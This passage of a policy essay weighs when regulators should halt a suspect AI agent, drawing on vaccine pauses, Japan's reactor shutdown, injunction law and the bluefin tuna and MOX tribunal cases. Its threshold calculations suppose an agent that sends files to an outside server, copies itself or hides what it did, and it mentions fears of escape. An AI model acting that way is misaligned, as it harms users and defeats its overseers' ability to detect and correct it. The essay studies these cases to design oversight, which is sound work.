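Evidence about the vaccines came quickly because millions of people had already taken them. Symptoms of the clotting syndrome began six to 15 days after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, with a median of eight, so a ten-day halt was long enough for more than half of the cases from the last doses to appear. Serious reactor accidents, by contrast, are so rare that regulators would learn little about the risk from a few more years without one, whether the reactors were on or off. Inspectors can learn whether a plant would withstand a given earthquake, but that takes much longer than counting patients.

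Pausing vaccination produced little of the evidence about the vaccines. The new Johnson & Johnson cases came from people who had already had the vaccine, so officials were learning by waiting and would have received the same reports if vaccination had continued. The halt may have made doctors more alert, but a warning alone could have done much of that. Continuing vaccination could also add evidence. Britain never paused the AstraZeneca vaccine and had given more doses of it than other European countries, so its regulator had more cases to study. In Japan, the reactor shutdown helped more, because engineers can inspect and upgrade some parts of a plant only when it is off.

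Deaths are permanent in all three cases, but the halts differed in what else they destroyed. The vaccine programmes survived, and few countries abandoned the AstraZeneca vaccine altogether. Some people may still have missed their only chance to be vaccinated. American health departments had been using the single-dose Johnson & Johnson vaccine for people who were hard to reach twice, such as homeless or housebound people, and a mobile clinic that cancels a visit may not find the same people again.

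Japan lost much more. Only 32 of the 54 reactors it had in 2011 remain operable, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026). The accident itself destroyed several of the others, and some might have closed even without the shutdown. But a long halt can easily become permanent when a company has an ageing plant that needs expensive upgrades.

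The vaccine halts ended when designated experts answered a specific question. European countries were waiting for the EMA's review, and the American committee met twice in ten days. The European halts arguably ended too soon, because the most useful evidence about younger people came later, but governments could respond to that evidence with age limits instead of another general halt. A halt can end before every question is answered if a narrower restriction can deal with the remaining ones.

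Japan had no equivalent date or single question. Its regulator reviews each reactor separately and requires safety upgrades, so a restart depends on completing that work as well as on evidence. The 15th reactor, at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, restarted only in early 2026, and the total was still 15 in October, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). As of March, eight of the 17 other operable reactors had not applied to restart. The future of five of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's seven reactors remains undecided, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026).

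### Where AI differs

An AI company that halts faces a greater threat from rivals than these organisations did. Japanese households could not switch to another power company until 2016, and the power companies could recover some of their extra costs through higher prices. Vaccine makers had competitors, but these mostly made the halts less harmful. A study by Deiana and others, which Carrieri and colleagues summarise, found that Italians moved towards the Pfizer vaccine after the AstraZeneca suspension, which meant that many people still got protection. Customers of a halted AI system could also switch, but they might move to one with the same fault, and the company that halted might never win them back.

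Harm from AI may also be harder to count. Vaccine regulators knew roughly how many doses people had received and how common clots normally were, and they still nearly missed the syndrome because they counted all clots together. Nobody knows how often AI agents normally send files to the wrong server. If an agent copied itself, there would be no patient for a doctor to report, and if it hid what it had done, a month without recorded incidents would be weak evidence of safety. Like reactor accidents, the worst failures might come after years in which none were recorded.

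The harm from an AI halt could be just as hard to see. Death certificates in Japan didn't list electricity prices as a cause, so researchers needed years of data from many cities to find those deaths, and they still disagree about what happened in the summers. If a halt delayed a medical AI system, the patients who would have benefited would be hard to identify, whereas anyone harmed by a system that stayed in use might be on the news the next day. A regulator that considered only the cases it heard about could therefore keep a halt in place for too long.

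## How strong the suspicion must be, and when a halt should end

A regulator is less likely to let a halt drag on if it decides at the start how much suspicion justifies the halt and which findings would end it. The example of the company whose agent sends files to an outside server gives figures for both.

### The weakest suspicion that justifies a halt

Rearranging the general condition gives the lowest probability of a real breach at which a halt beats continuing while investigating:

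p > c / (s × L × h)

Here c is the cost of the halt, s is the detection rate, L is the loss from a real breach, and h is the chance that the harm comes before the evidence. With the usual figures for c, s and L, and an h of 0.5, the threshold is 2 / (0.8 × 80 × 0.5), or 6.25%.

Shutting the agent down for good requires a stronger suspicion than halting it. If no more evidence were coming, the company would compare a loss of 80 with a gain of 10, and shutting down would beat carrying on only if the probability of a breach exceeded 11.1%. A halt can be right on evidence too weak for that final decision. At a probability of 8%, halting is worth 5, continuing while investigating 4.44, carrying on regardless 2.8, and shutting down 0. In August OpenAI described its grounds for thinking that Astra might be a Critical model as "preliminary evidence". On this reasoning, such evidence can be enough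 to justify a halt.

At a threshold of 6.25%, 15 out of every 16 halts would involve an innocent agent. That is what the policy should produce, but it would look bad in an annual report, and a regulator judged by its share of correct suspicions would halt too rarely.

If the suspicion is above 28%, the company should shut the agent down immediately rather than halt it and wait, because the report would clear the agent too rarely to make up for the cost of the halt and the breaches that the investigation misses. The range of suspicion in which a halt is best therefore depends on how fast the harm comes and how much the halt costs.

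| Chance that harm comes first (h) | Halt cost of 1 | Halt cost of 2 | Halt cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.6% | Never | Never |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 15.6% | Never |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 4.6% | 7.7% |

The table shows the minimum probability of a breach at which a halt is the best choice. "Never" means that whenever the suspicion is strong enough for a halt to beat continuing, shutting down for good is better still. In the bottom row, the formula alone gives lower figures, such as 3.1% for a halt cost of 2. But a company with a suspicion that weak would do better to continue and ignore the report, so the minimum rises to 4.6%.

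Slow harm and costly halts both raise the threshold, as do the complications from earlier sections. With h at 0.5 and a halt cost of 2, the threshold rises to 8.3% if detection falls to 70% during the halt, and to about 10.3% if the halt has a 20% chance of ending the project. Pausing a single training run costs little, so it makes sense even on weak evidence, as OpenAI does under the 30-minute rule that Fortune reported.

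### When to lift it

Suppose the company halts at a suspicion of 10% and the investigation clears the agent. The probability of a real breach falls to about 2.4% (0.02 out of 0.83). That is below the level that would justify starting a halt, so the company should resume rather than halt again to repeat the same investigation.

A flag raises the probability of a breach to about 47%, as calculated earlier. That is above the 11.1% threshold, so the agent should stay off. But a regulator that could extend the stop only if a breach were more likely than not would have to let the agent run again. The legal test for keeping an agent off after a flag should therefore depend on the size of the possible loss, as the threshold does.

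One favorable report should not cancel a flag. If a second investigation of the same quality cleared the agent, the probability would fall only to 16.5%, still too high to resume. A third favorable investigation would lower it to 4.2%. These figures assume that the investigations' errors are independent, which they won't be if each team reads the same incomplete logs.

The hardest case is an inconclusive investigation. If the engineers expect to learn nothing more, further halting has no option value, and the company has to decide as if the choice were permanent. It should restart the agent if the suspicion stands at 10%, but keep it off at 15%. Whoever orders the agent kept off should defend the decision as a permanent shutdown, based on the expected harm, because calling it an interim halt would wrongly imply that the company is waiting for more information.

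A thorough search that finds nothing is different from an unproductive investigation. If the search would have exposed 80% of real breaches, finding nothing counts as clearing the suspicion.

Each extension also needs its own justification. Suppose the suspicion is still 10%, a real breach has a 10% chance of doing its harm in the coming week, and another week of halt costs 0.5. Extending is worthwhile only if that week's work has at least a 62.5% chance of exposing a real breach. Engineers who ask for more time should therefore be able to say how they would use it.

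### The formula for preliminary injunctions

Courts have long had to make the same kind of decision. A preliminary injunction is an order that restrains someone until the court decides the case. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that judges should use these orders to minimize the irreparable harm from deciding early and wrongly. The appeals judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula. According to Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a court should grant the injunction only if

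P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning can therefore get an injunction if refusing it would do more than one and a half times as much harm as granting it.

The case concerned a small maker of surgical staplers that had tried to drop its distributor. The distributor held at least $10 million of unsold stock, and the maker was close to bankruptcy, so the distributor might not have been able to collect damages after a trial. Posner also considered whether the injunction could push the maker into bankruptcy, which is the danger that q represents in the AI example. He counted only the additional losses bankruptcy would cause, such as the cost of the proceedings,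 rather than everything the shareholders might lose, because bankruptcy mostly redistributes losses from a business that has already failed.

The formula has no separate term for learning, but P partly accounts for it. Brooks (2023) points out that a court that is only 75% sure who is right can already be certain who will win if it knows it will learn nothing more. P would then be 1 or 0. A value between 0 and 1 means that the court might still change its mind.

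Applied carefully, the formula comes very close to the general condition. If the engineers' report stands in for the trial and h is 0.5, then P, the chance of a flag, is 17%. In a flagged case, the average harm that comes too early is 47% of 40, or about 18.8. Multiplying the two gives 3.2, which equals the left side of the general condition. The right side is 83% of the halt cost, or 1.66, because the formula ignores the cost to a defendant who loses. This lowers the threshold for a halt from 6.25% to about 5.4%.

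The formula leaves out learning if it is applied carelessly. A judge who took P as the probability of a real breach and Hp as the whole loss of 80 would ignore both the investigation's mistakes and the chance of stopping the harm later. The threshold would drop to about 2.4%, and even a cleared agent would be a borderline case for a halt.

### Making the order depend on what comes next

In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray (2026) argues that courts should treat learning as a separate variable, alongside the harms of acting and of not acting. Current practice does not emphasize learning, and judges routinely assess an injunction once and then leave it in place until judgment. In line with the ending rule, Bray recommends that courts issue more orders with an expiry date and ask the parties for milestones that would show whether to extend or dissolve them.

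Bray gives another reason for an expiry date. A judge who has publicly predicted the outcome may find it hard to abandon the prediction, so the first order can distort later learning. The same could easily happen to a regulator that has announced a suspected breach. If the order lapses unless renewed, the regulator can change course without publicly reversing itself.

Bray notes that a court can learn how a new regulation works by letting it take effect, and recommends narrow injunctions that protect the plaintiff while the regulation applies to everyone else. An AI regulator could similarly stop an agent from handling medical records but let it keep sorting invoices, if that work would reveal the same fault.

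Compensation can reduce the halt cost only for the company. American federal rules require a plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction to post security, which can compensate a defendant who was wrongly restrained, though Bray says courts often ignore the requirement. Compensating cleared companies would make AI halts fairer and might discourage frivolous ones. It would not recover lost research or help patients who went without treatment, so a regulator should still count those losses in the halt cost, c.

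Brooks goes further than Bray and would drop the balancing of harms altogether. His objection is that the law has already weighed the harms in deciding what to forbid, so a judge who weighs them again is replacing the law with a private view of good policy. What distinguishes an early decision is that the court can revisit it. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also connects irreparable harm to the value of staying flexible while new information comes in, but Brooks makes that the only consideration besides the legal merits. A court should choose remedy A over remedy B when

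p × ΩB > (1 − p) × ΩA

where p is the probability that A will prove right, and each Ω is the share of that remedy's effects that will become permanent before the final ruling.

In Brooks's example, a prisoner raises a new argument against the death penalty shortly before an execution, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance of eventually accepting it. Delaying for a year makes 5% of the effects of a permanent stay irreversible, while the execution makes all of its effects irreversible at once. Multiplying each share by the chance that the choice is wrong gives 0.4 for execution and 0.03 for delay, so the judge should delay, even though the execution is probably lawful in the judge's view. With the same 5% and 100% shares, any chance above about 5% of accepting the argument would justify the delay.

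The test is much less favorable to an AI halt because it leaves out the size of the loss. Suppose continuing makes half of its effects permanent before the report, and halting makes a fifth of its effects permanent (the loss of 2 from halting, out of a possible gain of 10). The suspicion would then have to exceed about 29%. Brooks's reasoning suits a judge applying a statute, who has no mandate to decide how bad a breach is, but it suits a company or a safety regulator poorly. Someone there has to judge how much worse it is to miss a breach than to stop an innocent agent for three weeks, and a red line that forbids the act doesn't settle that.

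### Tuna and plutonium

International courts make such decisions with even less certainty about the science. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order Japan to stop its experimental fishing until an arbitration panel could hear the dispute. All three countries agreed that the stock was at its lowest level ever, but Japan argued that the experiment would not make things worse and was necessary to find out how well the stock could recover.

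The Tribunal admitted that it could not conclusively assess the evidence, but it acted four weeks after the request. By 18 votes to 4, it limited each of the three countries to its last agreed annual quota, which for Japan was 6,065 tonnes, unless they agreed otherwise. Japan could continue its experiment only with the others' consent or by counting the catch against its quota. Judge Warioba, who dissented, thought the Tribunal had no right to set catch limits on inconclusive evidence.

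The order cleverly capped Japan's fishing instead of halting it. Japan had argued for learning by doing, and the order allowed research fishing but made Japan give up commercial catch in exchange, so the total pressure on the stock didn't rise. A regulator could do the same with a suspect AI agent by fixing the total number of tasks it may run and letting the company choose how many of them to use for tests.

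Two years later, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to suspend Britain's authorization of the MOX plant, which was to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. The Tribunal declined because it did not consider the situation urgent enough to justify a suspension in the short time before an arbitration panel could take over. But it ordered the two countries to consult at once and exchange information about the possible consequences for the Irish Sea.

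The Tribunal appealed to "prudence and caution" in both rulings, so the phrase can't explain why the results differed. Timing explains more. The tuna stock was already depleted, and Japan planned further experimental fishing in 2000 and 2001. In the plant case, the Tribunal saw little urgency in the weeks before the panel took over, which amounts to a low h. It let the plant proceed during the investigation, and its order made the investigation more likely to happen. The Tribunal did not quantify these judgments, and two cases are too few to show that it follows the general condition. But they show that a court can act before the science is settled without stopping everything.

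### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows, so a big enough catastrophe would seem to justify a halt on almost no evidence. If the loss in the example were 8 million instead of 80, a suspicion of one in 1.6 million would be enough. Lifting the halt would be nearly impossible, because a company that started with a suspicion of 10% would need eight independent clearing reports in a row before it could resume. Since someone can always imagine a way for an advanced AI system to cause a disaster, the argument could justify halting everything forever. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

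One requirement for an interim halt is an investigation that could settle the matter. Reading three weeks of logs can't test a vague fear that some AI system might one day escape. The detection rate is close to zero, so a halt would achieve little. This requirement rules out many far-fetched cases, but not all, because a large enough loss can outweigh even a very low detection rate. It doesn't affect the case for a permanent ban, which doesn't depend on learning.

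A better reply is that halting can also cause catastrophes. Suppose a halt adds a 0.1% chance of the same disaster, perhaps because a less careful rival takes the lead. The suspicion then has to exceed 0.25% to justify a halt, however large the loss, because the loss is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. This reply depends on the estimate of the added risk, which is about as hard to make as the estimate of the original risk. Still, anyone who counts remote disasters from continuing has to count those from halting too.

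Courts can use a cruder test. Bray argues that they should refuse any injunction unless the plaintiff shows a serious question on the merits, which is necessary for an order but never sufficient. An AI regulator could likewise require specific evidence about a specific system, such as an unexplained file transfer, before it multiplies the probability of harm by the size of the loss. Engineers cannot tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, so below a certain point the probability in that formula is a guess. Without an evidence requirement, a competitor could also stop a rival's product by describing a sufficiently terrible accident.

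Brooks's test avoids the problem more completely because it doesn't depend on the size of the loss, but it therefore treats a leaked spreadsheet and a leaked model alike. The evidence floor has a smaller drawback. It would miss catastrophes that gave no warning, but an interim halt is a poor defense against those anyway, because there would be no suspicion to investigate. Permanent precautions, such as sealed test environments and good logs, suit them better.
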